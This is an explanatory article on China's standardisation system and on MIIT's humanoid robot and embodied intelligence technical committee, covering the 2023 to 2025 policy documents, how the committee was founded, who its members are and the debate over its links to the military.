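# The HEIS Meeting and the Bodies That Write China's Humanoid Robot Standards

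## How standards are made in China

On 28 February 2026, a committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) held the HEIS meeting in Beijing on standards for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. There it released a standard system, which is a plan of the standards the industry needs. Press reports called it a national standard system, which makes it sound like a set of rules for every robot maker in China.

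The plan sets no technical requirements for any product. The committee works on sector standards, which the ministry approves and which are normally voluntary.

The committee covers both humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a human body, with a torso, arms, and usually a head and legs, though some makers put the upper body on wheels. Embodied intelligence is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. The two only partly overlap. A warehouse arm that learns to grasp unfamiliar objects has embodied intelligence but isn't humanoid, while a humanoid that replays a fixed dance routine has little embodied intelligence.

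### The kinds of standard and their legal force

China's Standardization Law sorts standards by who issues them. It defines standards as technical requirements that need to be uniform across a field, according to *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), an English translation from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The country's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), has handled standards under the name Standardization Administration of China (SAC) since 2018.

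| Kind | Number begins with | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | GB | The State Council, or SAMR and SAC with its authorisation | Binding |
| Recommended national | GB/T | SAMR and SAC | Voluntary |
| Sector (or "industry") | An industry code and /T, such as SJ/T for electronics or YD/T for communications | The ministry for that industry | Voluntary |
| Local | DB | Provincial standards departments, and some cities with their permission | Voluntary |
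| Group | T/ | An association, learned society or alliance | Voluntary; members may agree to apply it |
| Enterprise | Q/ | The company itself | Binding on the company that declares it |

Mandatory national standards cover health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. A ministry such as MIIT proposes the standard and organises the drafting and technical review. SAMR and SAC decide whether the project goes ahead, and they number the finished text. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that does not meet a mandatory standard. Offenders face administrative penalties, and prosecution if the breach is a crime.

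Under SAMR's *Administrative Measures for Sector Standards* (行业标准管理办法, 2023), a ministry may write a sector standard only where no recommended national standard exists, and must withdraw it once a corresponding national standard takes effect. SAMR also rules out sector standards for general products and for requirements that cut across ministries or industries. This last limit could complicate the writing of sector standards for humanoid robots, which companies hope to sell to factories, hospitals and homes.

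A voluntary standard can still be binding in practice, especially when a regulation cites it. SESEC, commenting on SAMR's sector rules, gives the example of three recommended machinery standards for industrial trucks, JB/T 3244, JB/T 9012 and JB/T 3300. Manufacturers have to meet them because a safety regulation for special-purpose vehicles refers to them.

A company can also become bound by a standard by disclosing that it follows it. The Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and a company whose product falls short of a disclosed standard is liable under civil law. If a company discloses nothing, the authorities can order it to do so and can publicise a refusal. SAMR's *Measures for Promoting Enterprise Standardization* (企业标准化促进办法, 2023) add that a company must produce to some standard and must write its own if no relevant one exists, as a robot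 maker in a field without standards would have to do.

SAMR's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (国家标准管理办法, 2022) encourage the use of recommended national standards in government purchasing, infrastructure and public services. They don't require it, but a city that cites a GB/T standard as a requirement in a tender makes it a condition for every bidder. The rules for sector standards have no similar provision, though buyers can still ask for products that meet those standards.

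The Chinese text of the revised rules bars ministries from writing licensing or certification requirements into sector standards. Xinhua's *China revises industrial standards regulation* (2023) reported this more broadly, as a ban on using sector standards to issue licences and certifications. A certification body can still choose a sector standard as the basis for its tests, and if buyers come to expect the certificate, the standard matters commercially even though it has no legal force of its own.

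### Committees, secretariats and working groups

A technical committee is a panel of specialists from companies, research institutes, universities and government who organise the drafting of standards and review the results. It cannot publish standards itself. Members of one new MIIT committee will propose standards, attend reviews, vote, and monitor the committee's leadership and spending, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Sector TC on Intelligent Manufacturing*. A person may sit on at most two MIIT committees at a time.

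A host organisation runs the committee's office, called the secretariat, and generally helps to pay for it. In MIIT's founding plan for a committee on pilot production in manufacturing, for example, the host supplies working conditions and funds. Because the secretariat prepares meetings and circulates drafts before a vote, the host has some influence over which work moves quickly. The host of the humanoid committee (MIIT/TC8) is the Chinese Institute of Electronics (CIE, 中国电子学会), a learned society, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. CIE also issues group standards under rules it adopted in 2020, so it can work on the same subject at two levels.

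A "working group" can be either a standing group that covers part of a committee's field or a temporary team that writes a single standard. The humanoid committee has six standing working groups.

Committees under SAC and those under MIIT do similar work on different types of standards. SAC sets up the national committees and entrusts them to draft, consult on, review and interpret recommended national standards. Ministries can also commission these committees to draft and review mandatory ones. An MIIT committee prepares sector standards for MIIT's approval and cannot put a draft forward as a national standard on its own authority. Some ministries allow their committees to draft national standards on request. The Ministry of Transport's *Measures for Technical Committees* (交通运输行业专业标准化技术委员会管理办法) allow this, for example, but do not apply to MIIT.

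SAC can also demand an explanation and set a deadline for correction if a ministry's sector standard breaks SAMR's rules on scope, numbering or filing. If the ministry misses the deadline, SAC can announce that the standard is void.

MIIT set up the first of its present series of technical committees, for artificial intelligence, at the end of 2024, as Xinhua reported in *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025). By February 2026 the ministry was proposing 11 more, in fields from machine tools to pharmaceuticals, according to SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on 11 New Standardization Technical Committees*.

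Under SAMR's rules, ministries should not add a sector committee for a specialism if a national committee can already meet the industry's needs. Two national bodies already worked in fields close to humanoid robots: the robot committee (SAC/TC 591) and the AI subcommittee (SAC/TC 28/SC 42). MIIT implied that these two were not enough by founding a third body, but SAMR's rules do not specify who makes that judgement.

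### From proposal to announcement

SAMR prescribes the same basic sequence for sector standards in every ministry. The MIIT-specific details below draw on the ministry's *Implementing Rules for Consumer Goods Sector Standards* (消费品工业行业标准制定管理实施细则（暂行）, 2011). Those rules cover light industry, textiles and packaging. They do not govern robots, but they illustrate the ministry's method.

Anyone can propose a standard, including a company or a private citizen. The proposer fills in a form, the technical committee examines it, and an intermediary such as an industry federation passes the proposal to the ministry. The ministry accepts proposals year-round. Before approving one, it must check that no recommended national standard or related standards project covers the same subject.

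MIIT then collects proposals into batches and publishes each batch as a draft plan for public comment. It published the draft *Fourteenth Batch of Sector Standard Projects for 2024* (2024年第十四批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）) in December 2024. A proposal becomes an official project only when MIIT issues the final plan after the comments. The *First Batch of Sector Standard Projects for 2025* (2025年第一批行业标准制修订计划) marked priority projects with one to five stars.

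A team of researchers, manufacturers and users writes the draft. The draft comes with an explanatory note that sets out the grounds for each technical figure, the test results, any patents and the main disagreements. The committee publishes both for comment. Under the 2011 rules, the ministry treats silence as consent, and the drafters must give reasons for each comment they reject. If they change the technical content substantially, they must consult again.

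The committee then reviews the revised draft, at a meeting or by letter. Three quarters of all members must agree, counting absent members in the total. SAMR bars the people who drafted a standard from reviewing it, which matters because the industry is young and the same few companies supply many of the experts.

The final text goes back to the ministry, where a senior official approves it. The ministry then publishes an announcement, which can cover many standards at once. For example, MIIT (2013) approved 811 standards, from chemicals to shipbuilding. Finally, the ministry files the standard with SAC.

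Official time limits are looser for sector standards than for national ones:

| Step | Sector standard | Recommended national standard |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of the project | No set length | At least 30 days |
| From project approval to submission of the final text | No general limit | 18 months, with an extension of up to 6 |
| Public comment on the draft | At least 30 days (30 working days in MIIT's consumer-goods rules) | At least 60 days |
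| Filing with SAC | Within 60 days of publication and before the standard takes effect | Not needed |
| Re-examination | Normally within 5 years | Normally within 5 years |

The comment periods are the usual minimums, and SAMR sets no fixed time for proposals, technical review or approval on either route. The required wait is therefore about one month for a sector standard and three months for a national one, which gives a ministry in a hurry good reason to start with the sector route.

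On the national route, SAC, not the ministry, approves the project and the finished text. A specialist evaluation body examines the proposal at the start and the paperwork at the end. Mandatory national standards are allowed more time than recommended ones, 24 months with a possible extension of 12, and China must also notify the World Trade Organization of them during the comment period. The planned times for recommended standards are close to the legal limit. Projects in MIIT's *Second Batch of Recommended National Standard Projects for 2024* (2024年第二批推荐性国家标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）) had 16 or 18 months.

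### What a standard system is

A standard system divides a field into parts and lists the standards that each part has or needs. New committees routinely draw one up, and MIIT's plan for the pilot-production committee includes this among the committee's first duties.

An invented example shows the difference between such a plan and a standard. An entry in a standard system might read, "Complete machines; two-legged robots; test method for standing up after a fall; recommended standard; to be drafted." A clause in the eventual standard might read, "Placed face down on a level floor, the robot shall stand up within 20 seconds in at least nine of ten trials." An engineer can test a robot against the clause but not against the entry. At the entry stage, nobody has yet settled the time limit or the number of trials, and the standard may never appear.

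The plan still matters in practice because MIIT uses such plans to choose projects. In its guidance for the first batch of 2025 projects, MIIT gave priority to standards from the key areas of each field's plan. A company that wants its test method to become a sector standard has a better chance if the plan already lists the subject.

Some standard systems have national standing. In March 2025 MIIT and SAC jointly issued the *National Guide to the Intelligent Manufacturing Standard System* (国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024版）) and told provincial authorities, industry associations and standards bodies to carry it out. Such a joint guide sets no requirements that products must meet, but SAC's signature matters because SAC controls which national standards go ahead. The humanoid plan of February 2026 came out at a meeting of MIIT's own committee, and SESEC mentions no role for SAC in issuing it.

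## 2023 to mid-2025: the ministry's plans and the proposal for a committee

MIIT first included humanoid robots in its standards planning in August 2023, when it and three other departments issued a plan for standards in new industries up to 2035. Later that year MIIT published a policy for the humanoid industry alone, and in September 2024 it proposed a technical committee. The three documents cover who should write the requirements for robots, on what subjects and in what order, but they contain no requirements that a robot must meet.

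### The two policy documents of 2023

The August plan, MIIT's *Implementation Plan for the Pilot Project on New Industry Standardization* (新产业标准化领航工程实施方案（2023－2035年）), covers eight emerging industries, such as new-energy vehicles and shipbuilding, and nine "future industries". Humanoid robots are listed fourth among the nine, after the metaverse, brain–computer interfaces and quantum information. For 2025, the four departments set targets of more than 2,000 new national and sector standards and more than 300 group standards across all the industries, with no separate figure for humanoids. The business news outlet Yicai nevertheless traces China's planning for humanoid standards to this document in its editorial *Improving the Standard System* (2026).

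The plan lists industrial robots separately, under high-end equipment, with their own standards on terminology, performance, safety and data, so the departments were already treating humanoids as a separate field. They did not explain the split, but it made a separate committee easier to justify later.

For humanoids, the departments divided the standards into those to develop now (研制) and those that needed preparatory study first (预研). The first group covered terminology, a common robot body, the structure of complete machines, social ethics, perception, navigation, interaction with people, autonomous decisions and the control of groups of robots. The second covered components, applications and the grading of robots' abilities.

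Safety did too, including electromechanical safety and data privacy, which is surprising because these heavy machines can fall on people. A binding rule on electrical safety was still a proposal in December 2026, when MIIT invited objections in its *Request for Comments on Nine Mandatory National Standard Projects* (2026).

Under the plan, group standards are for responding quickly to new technology and market demand, and sector standards are for key technologies, test methods, important products and typical applications. The departments encouraged policymakers to cite suitable standards in industrial policy.

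They asked only for new technical bodies to be set up in emerging fields at a suitable time, and did not mention a committee for humanoids. MIIT's 2024 proposal for an Internet of Things committee (工业和信息化部物联网标准化技术委员会筹建方案) quotes that request as a reason for setting up the committee.

The second document of 2023 was MIIT's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (人形机器人创新发展指导意见). The law firm Akin Gump's summary of the same name (2023) dates it to 20 October. MIIT published it on 2 November, according to Global Times' *China issues guidance on humanoid robot development* (2023).

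Most of the text is industrial policy. MIIT wanted mass production of humanoids by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027, and it listed the technologies that companies should master, from AI "brains" to dexterous hands. In the one paragraph on standards, MIIT asked for a study of a standards roadmap, a survey of what the supply chain needed, and a standard system for the industry. The August plan had called for a standards roadmap for the metaverse, brain–computer interfaces and quantum information, but not for robots.

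MIIT gave four priorities for the standards: common foundations, system evaluation, safety and trustworthiness, and industry applications. It wanted faster work on national, sector and group standards, and wider use of Chinese standards abroad. For testing, it asked for inspection methods; measurable indicators of intelligence, reliability and safety; and laboratories that could serve companies and buyers who wanted certificates.

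The guiding opinions do not mention a standards committee either. MIIT did suggest an industry club, the Humanoid Robot Hundred (人形机器人百人会), for technical exchange and for matching suppliers with customers.

### The 2024 proposal

MIIT opened a public consultation on the committee on 30 September 2024 and accepted comments until 6 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the establishment plan for the standardization technical committee*. The consultation document, MIIT's *Plan for Establishing a Humanoid Robot Standardization Technical Committee* (工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案), is about two pages long and sets out the committee's scope, a draft standard system, the intended membership and a work plan.

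The scope has four elements:

- study what standards the field needs, propose a standard system and suggest projects to the ministry;
- write and revise sector standards in the five parts of the draft system;
- study and write sector standards for particular uses, namely manufacturing, logistics, security patrols, disaster rescue, dangerous work, entertainment and other services, and care in the home;
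- publicise the standards and train people to use them.

The proposal concerns sector standards, so it does not support the later report in TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) that the committee would oversee national standards. The proposal's list of uses also extends well beyond the factories and electronics companies that MIIT normally deals with. Standards for rescue and care robots could therefore be restricted by SAMR's limit on sector standards that cut across ministries. In the proposal, MIIT addresses this only by promising in general terms to stay in contact with other Chinese standards bodies.

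The draft system has five parts: common foundations, safety, complete machines and key technologies, components and assemblies, and applications. It draws on the subjects of the 2023 documents but arranges them differently.

| Subject | August 2023 plan | Guiding opinions, late 2023 | Committee proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common foundations | Develop now | A priority | A part of the system |
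| Complete machines and key technologies | Mostly develop now | Not a separate priority | A part of the system |
| Components | Preparatory study | Not a separate priority | A part of the system |
| Testing and grading | Preparatory study | A priority, as "system evaluation" | No separate part, but in the work plan |
| Safety | Preparatory study | A priority | A part of the system |
| Applications | Preparatory study | A priority | A part of the system |

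The extra detail on machines and components suited an industry where many companies supply parts to one another. Testing no longer had its own heading, perhaps because every part of the system needs test methods.

MIIT planned to invite officials, heads of research institutes or well-known academics to lead the committee, with specialists from companies, institutes and universities as members. It named CIE to host the secretariat.

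The proposal gives no reason for choosing a learned society, and neither does SESEC or *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025), a critical analysis of the committee. CIE was still a natural candidate. Cheung describes it as an academic and industry organisation directly under the ministry, so choosing it kept the committee's office close to MIIT. CIE also had an early public role in the field. In November 2023, after MIIT released the guiding opinions, CIE's vice secretary-general, Liang Liang, explained the importance of humanoids to the press (Cui and Chen, 2023, *Humanoid Robot R&D to Drive Advanced Tech*). Liang later became the committee's secretary-general. But these links do not show why MIIT preferred CIE to CESI, which hosts the AI subcommittee's secretariat and has more experience of running standards committees.

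The work plan starts with the most urgent standards. MIIT put four subjects in this group:

- **Perception and decision-making:** how well a robot senses its surroundings and chooses what to do.
- **Manipulation and task performance:** how well it handles objects and completes a job.
- **Interfaces of core components:** the connections between parts such as joints, sensors and controllers. With a common interface, a manufacturer could replace one supplier's joint with another's without redesigning the arm.
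- **Simulation and testing:** how to try out a robot in software and then measure the real machine.

The next group consisted of preparatory studies on manufacturing, harsh or unusual environments, home services, and safety and ethics. So although safety had its own part in the draft system, it was not among the first standards to write. Terminology was not on the urgent list either, although the August plan had marked it for immediate development and the other standards would need agreed definitions.

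By the time MIIT founded the committee in December 2025, it had added data collection to the list and moved safety up. Huanqiu's *Good News for the Humanoid Robot Industry* (人形机器人产业迎利好, 2025) lists the urgent subjects at that point as multimodal perception, data collection, general technology for complete machines and general safety principles.

MIIT also proposed that the committee work out "standards and certification methods" for components, perception, drive control, testing, system safety and industry uses. Under SAMR's rules, any certification scheme would have to be separate from the sector standards. The proposal sets no deadlines or target number of standards.

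### The Shanghai standards and the gap at national level

While MIIT was preparing its committee, organisations in Shanghai were publishing standards. The best known are two guidelines from the city's Pudong district, one for classifying humanoid robots and their applications, and one for grading embodied intelligence. The National and Local Co-built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center released them with leading companies, according to *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025), Tongji University's interview with one of the centre's managers and a Tongji economist.

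The guideline on robots has four levels, L1 to L4, which describe a machine's intelligence, movement, manipulation and ability to work. The guideline on embodied intelligence has five, G1 to G5, which describe the capability of the AI model and the kind of data behind it. Xing Boyang, who heads the centre's research and development, said in the interview that the drafters had trouble deciding what counts as a humanoid and how to separate levels G1 to G5. Xing added that companies needed common data formats because training a large model takes terabytes of data, and collecting it without a shared standard wastes labour and computing power.

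The Tongji page calls these the "first batch of national" standards, a misleading translation of 全国首批, which means the first batch in the country. The interviewer correctly calls them group standards, which are voluntary.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association issued another group standard, T/SAIAS 018—2024, on 16 November 2024. Its *Construction Guidelines for Corpus of Embodied Intelligence* (具身智能语料库建设导则) give advice on collecting, cleaning, labelling and checking the data that train robots. The introduction to a later draft revision cites MIIT's guiding opinions as policy support and the two Pudong guidelines as a basis for technical grading, which suggests that a small group of related local standards was forming. One example in the draft defines a moment of data as a single frame at 30 frames per second, which lasts about 33 milliseconds, but gives its length as 100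 milliseconds. In January 2025 the association was working on another draft, on codes for the status information that humanoids report (人形机器人状态监控信息分类与编码).

Companies could use these documents quickly, which was the purpose of group standards in the August 2023 plan. But any other association could also publish a six-level scale, and a manufacturer could pick whichever one made its robot look best. MIIT's proposal does not mention the Shanghai standards or any plan to replace them. A ministry committee could add a common reference for the whole industry, written by a wider group and approved by MIIT. Huanqiu's report on the founding describes a similar problem, in which standards lagged behind the industry, incompatible interfaces made cooperation expensive, and the lack of norms for applications hurt buyers' trust.

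Other countries had not solved the problem either. In September 2024, the robotics society of IEEE, an international engineering association, was only just setting up a study group to find out which humanoid standards to develop (Prather, 2024, *IEEE Launches New Study Group for Humanoids to Explore Current Standards Landscape*).

MIIT published a list of members more than a year after the consultation. Meanwhile, work on national standards went ahead on some of the same subjects. By April 2025 the authorities had approved work on standards for humanoids' perception, planning, motion control and task execution, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025).

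### How "embodied intelligence" joined the title

The 2024 proposal refers only to humanoid robots. The committee's title still mentioned only humanoid robots when MIIT published the proposed members on 24 November 2025, TechNode reported. According to SESEC, the title had become "Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence" by the time the ministry founded the committee on 26 December.

Neither SESEC nor Huanqiu gives a reason for the wider title, but the committee's changing work is a plausible one. Data collection had joined the urgent list by December, and the six-part standard system of February 2026 has a separate part for the robot's "brain". Training data and AI models can serve wheeled robots and factory arms as well as humanoids, so a committee for humanoids alone would have had a weaker claim to set standards for them. The wider title also brought the committee's scope closer to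 that of the AI subcommittee, which has its own working group on embodied intelligence.

MIIT has not used the longer phrase consistently since then. The title of the draft national guideline it released in August 2026 mentions only humanoid robots, according to Xinhua.

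## November and December 2025: the committee is founded

MIIT published a list of 65 proposed members for the humanoid committee on 24 November 2025, more than a year after opening the consultation. By the founding meeting on 26 December, the committee had 76 members and had taken its longer title. The final list gives each member's name, position and employer, so readers can work out which parts of the industry are represented and which groups are not. Membership is weaker evidence of what the committee intends to do, though one analyst has used the November list to argue that the committee serves China's military.

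### From 65 names to 76

MIIT put the November names out for public comment, Huanqiu reported at the time. The step was routine, since MIIT had done the same two months earlier with the members of a working group on service-oriented manufacturing, according to SESEC. The committee did not exist yet, but some English-language reports treated it as founded. They also described it as a national body, although its official title refers only to the ministry. KrASIA's *China forms humanoid robot committee* called it a "national humanoid robotics standards committee", and Cheung put "National" in its name.

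The coverage centred on two company founders whom MIIT had proposed as deputy chairs. Wang Xingxing, born in 1990, founded the robot maker Unitree. Peng Zhihui, born in 1993, worked at Huawei before co-founding the robot maker AGIBOT in February 2023.

The members who joined between November and December are harder to identify. TechNode, KrASIA and Cheung together identify about 25 of the 65, by name or by employer. All of them are on the final list, which SESEC translated as *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots*. The chair and the five deputy chairs are also the same. So MIIT seems to have added people without removing any of the prominent members.

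One likely newcomer is Ni Fenglei of the Harbin Institute of Technology. Cheung names the defence-linked universities on the November list but not Harbin, which also has defence links and is well known for robotics. Cheung would probably have mentioned Harbin if it had been on the list.

The order of the final list may also show which members were added. The members are roughly grouped by type, but eight companies come at the very end, after the telecoms and car companies, although six of them make robots and most other robot makers appear much earlier. The last three universities listed are Harbin, Beijing Jiaotong University and Xidian University. Together, these eight companies and three universities make 11, the difference between the two lists, and none of them appears in the three November and December reports. MIIT may have added the new members to the end of each group, but this is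 a guess from the layout, and the additions could have been different ones.

### The founding meeting

Zhitongcaijing (2025), a financial news service, published a long account of the meeting in Beijing. Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of MIIT, and Xu Xiaolan, who chairs CIE, spoke. An official from the ministry's science and technology department read out the decision to establish the committee. Officials from some provincial industry departments also attended.

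The members then held their first full session. They approved the committee's constitution, working rules for the secretariat and procedures for writing and revising standards, and discussed plans for a standard system. According to Huanqiu, the committee was to prepare a guide to building that system and to contact international standards organisations.

Xu is a vice-chair of the central committee of the China Zhi Gong Party, one of the eight minor parties that the Communist Party permits, as GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Industrial and Information Technology Ministry's Committee on Standardization* (2025) states. The English text at Zhitongcaijing calls Xu a vice-chair of the Communist Party's Central Committee, a translation error that would make Xu one of the most senior politicians in China.

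Xu isn't a member of the committee but has an interest in it as head of CIE, its host organisation. *China Electronics News* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Xu listed the committee among CIE's "platforms", alongside the World Robot Conference and the Humanoid Robot Hundred, the industry club that MIIT had suggested in 2023. The conference has grown to 220 exhibiting companies. CIE runs the office that circulates draft standards and also organises a trade show for many of the companies they affect. This should help it find experts and hear complaints early, but it also gives CIE a reason to stay on good terms with robot makers, which could make it reluctant to press for a standard they dislike.

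### The officers

SESEC gives a short description of most of the leading posts:

| Post | Holder | Employer | Role, according to SESEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Xie Shaofeng | MIIT, as chief engineer | Strategic oversight |
| Deputy chair and secretary-general | Liang Jing (梁靓) | CIE | Daily operations |
| Deputy chairs from companies | Wang Xingxing and Peng Zhihui | Unitree and AGIBOT | Representing leading humanoid companies |
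| Deputy chairs from innovation centres | Xiong Youjun and Jiang Lei | The Beijing and Shanghai centres | Keeping the work in line with national strategy |
| Deputy secretaries-general | Sun Chuanxing, Gong Huiqi and Wang Min | CESI, CAICT and MIIT's Fifth Institute | Sun is the main contact for the AI subcommittee's working group on embodied intelligence |

Liang Jing is the Liang Liang who spoke for CIE in 2023. The second character has two readings, and China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) uses the other one. Secretary-general is probably the most influential post on the committee from day to day. Cheung describes the secretary-general as responsible for shaping the agenda and building consensus.

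By the summer of 2026, *China Electronics News* was introducing Xie as chair of both the committee and the OpenAtom Foundation, which promotes open-source technology, but without a ministry title. In June 2026 the foundation led 88 organisations in starting an open-source community for humanoid robots, under MIIT's guidance. The two jobs overlap, because Xie argued that shared technology could give the industry agreed quality benchmarks and force companies to raise their own product standards. Xie was the only committee member listed as working in the ministry itself. If Xie has left, the committee may no longer include a serving ministry official, although MIIT still approves every standard.

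Jiang Lei's company operates the Shanghai innovation centre that released the two Pudong guidelines. Jiang, a deputy chair, therefore comes from a group that had already published a grading scale for humanoids, and would presumably like the ministry's standards to resemble it.

The three deputy secretaries-general come from research institutes with long experience of standards and testing. One of these, the Fifth Institute, also runs the secretariat of MIIT's committee on pilot production. CIE, CESI, CAICT and the Fifth Institute each also have a second person on the committee, as an ordinary member. CIE, rather than CESI, has the secretariat. CESI's experts also co-chair the working group on robot "brains", according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*.

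### Do companies hold a majority?

The members' employers divide as follows:

| Type of employer | Members | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 35 | 46% | Unitree, Huawei, Haier |
| Universities | 14 | 18% | Tsinghua, Peking, Beihang |
| MIIT and institutes tied to it | 10 | 13% | CESI, CAICT, the Fifth Institute |
| Other research institutes | 10 | 13% | Three institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
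| Regional innovation centres | 5 | 7% | Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Hubei, Chengdu |
| CIE | 2 | 3% | |
| **Total** | **76** | **100%** | |

SESEC states that more than half of the 76 members come from enterprises. The 35 ordinary companies make up less than half, but the statement holds if the five innovation centres also count as enterprises, which brings the total to 40, or 53%.

All five can arguably be counted as enterprises, since they are limited companies, but they also have a public purpose. The Beijing centre's job, for example, was to build shared hardware and software platforms and work on problems common to the industry, such as an open-source operating system, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center*. SESEC itself calls the Beijing and Shanghai centres state-owned. The 50% figure would therefore mislead a reader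 who takes "enterprise" to mean a business that competes for customers.

Two other members could also be counted as companies. The 43rd Research Institute belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group, and the Jianghuai Advanced Technology Center appears among the companies on the list. Including both brings the company total to 37, still less than half of the members. That total also includes state-owned groups such as China Mobile and China Southern Power Grid.

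A member's employer is also an imperfect guide to their loyalties. Cheung also links Xiong Youjun, who represents the Beijing centre, to the robot maker UBTech, which has its own member. Xu Chunshan, who represents the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, has the same name as the founder of a robotics company called 灵巧智能. If they are the same person, the industry has one more representative than the table shows.

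A simple majority cannot pass a standard, so the exact majority is less important. If the committee's own procedures follow the usual rule, approval takes three quarters of all members, or 57 votes. The companies and innovation centres together would need 17 more votes from the universities or research institutes. Under that rule, any 20 members could block a standard by withholding their votes, which companies could easily do if enough of them agreed.

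MIIT, its institutes and CIE have 12 seats. Four universities that MIIT administers (Beihang, the Beijing Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Science and Technology and Harbin) bring the total to 16. These members could not block a standard even if they all voted together, but MIIT has little need for their votes because it decides which projects start and whether to approve the finished text.

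### Which parts of the industry have seats

Robot makers hold more than half of the 35 company seats. The grouping below is approximate because several companies work in more than one field. XPENG, for example, makes both cars and a humanoid called Iron.

| Main business | Seats | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 20 | Unitree, AGIBOT, UBTech, Robotera, Galbot, SIASUN, Leju, LimX Dynamics, Booster, Fourier, DEEP Robotics, Noetix, Xiaomi Robot, Galaxea, AI² Robotics, X Square, EngineAI, CASBOT, Estun Codroid, GENISOM |
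| Robot parts | 3 | Inspire-Robots (hands), PaXini (touch sensors), Tsino-Dynatron (motor drives) |
| AI and internet services | 3 | Baidu, SenseTime, iFlytek |
| Telecoms and network equipment | 3 | Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile |
| Cars | 2 | Chery, XPENG |
| Home appliances | 2 | Haier, Hisense |
| Online retail and delivery | 1 | JD.com |
| Electricity grid | 1 | China Southern Power Grid |

The 20 robot makers are a small part of the industry. In January 2026 MIIT counted more than 140 humanoid manufacturers and over 330 models, according to World Internet Conference (2026). Most manufacturers therefore have no seat on the committee, and many will first see a draft when it is published for comment. Most of the well-known companies do have seats, which probably makes the standards more credible but also gives established companies a chance to write requirements that suit the machines they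 already sell.

Some companies sent their founders, including Wang, Peng and Gao Jiyang of Galaxea. Huawei sent You Fang, the head of its standardisation department. MIIT had already named You Fang to its 41-member AI committee, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). If You Fang is still a member, the humanoid committee seat is the second of the two that MIIT allows one person. A founder can immediately commit a company to a common design, while a specialist is more likely to have time to read every draft. A young company with a few hundred staff may not have such a specialist.

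The list has few parts suppliers, which is odd because MIIT's 2024 proposal put interfaces for core components among the most urgent standards. It has one company each for hands, touch sensors and motor drives, and none that specialises in batteries, gears or the precision screws that turn a motor's rotation into straight-line movement. Robot makers know what they want from a joint or a battery, but the supplier has to change its production line if the standard requires a different connector.

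Some of the suppliers without a seat on the committee are foreign, and all the companies on it are Chinese-owned, according to SESEC. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK make 90 percent of the special ball screws used for precise positioning, and most leading Chinese robot companies work with the US chipmaker Nvidia in some way, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Suppliers without a seat can still contribute through drafting teams and working groups, and more than 120 organisations helped prepare the standard system of February 2026.

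### Interests without a seat

Corporate buyers are fairly well represented. JD.com could use humanoids in warehouses, China Southern Power Grid for dangerous work on its network, and the car and appliance makers in their factories. Han Zhenfeng, from a natural hazards research institute under the Ministry of Emergency Management, can represent disaster rescue.

The people who would live or work beside the robots have no evident representative. The list includes no consumer association, trade union, insurer, hospital or care home. Yet the 2024 proposal included home care among the uses the committee would write standards for, and a robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed raises questions that a warehouse operator does not have to ask. An insurer would want to know what data the robot records before an accident, and a care worker would want to know how to stop it quickly with one hand.

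MERICS reports growing public worry about job security in China, amid estimates that robots could replace at least 70 percent of manufacturing jobs. A technical committee can't settle how many jobs disappear, but it can decide how fast a humanoid may move near a person and how much force it may use. Factory staff have direct experience of both.

Unlike the Chinese list, a draft membership list for an electronics committee at the Japanese Standards Association labels each member as a producer, a user or neutral. Two of the ten members are producers, four are users and four are neutral. The users represent a housewives' federation, an association of consumer advisers, the broadcaster NHK and the telecoms company NTT. Because organisations such as NHK and NTT can count as users, the labels do not guarantee seats for ordinary people, but they make an imbalance easy to see.

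Members from universities or MIIT's institutes may well take the public's side on safety, and anyone can comment on a published draft, but neither is as good as a seat on the committee. A commenter sees the text only after the drafters have made the main choices, and has no vote if they reject the comment.

### The argument about military use

Cheung's article appeared on 18 December 2025 in *China Brief*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. Cheung wrote it before the founding meeting and based it on the November list. The article argues that the committee is part of military–civil fusion, China's policy of developing civilian and military technology together, and calls the committee "a strategic coordination mechanism, not a neutral technical forum".

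According to Cheung, standards in China determine which products meet security rules, which ones public buyers can purchase and which technology an industry depends on for years. Organisations with military links have seats on the body that writes the standards, so Cheung expects military requirements to influence them, for instance through demands for secure communications or resistance to electromagnetic interference. The resulting robots would suit policing, military logistics and operations in contested areas as well as civilian work.

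Cheung's most direct evidence is the membership of Fan Chang, from CETC's 43rd Research Institute. CETC supplies electronic warfare and command systems to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the institute holds military laboratory certifications and has supported military aerospace programmes. Cheung then points to members from Beihang, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Science and Technology, three of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with deep ties to defence research. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China is not one of the seven but also does military work. The final list strengthens this part of the case because it includes Harbin, another of the Seven Sons.

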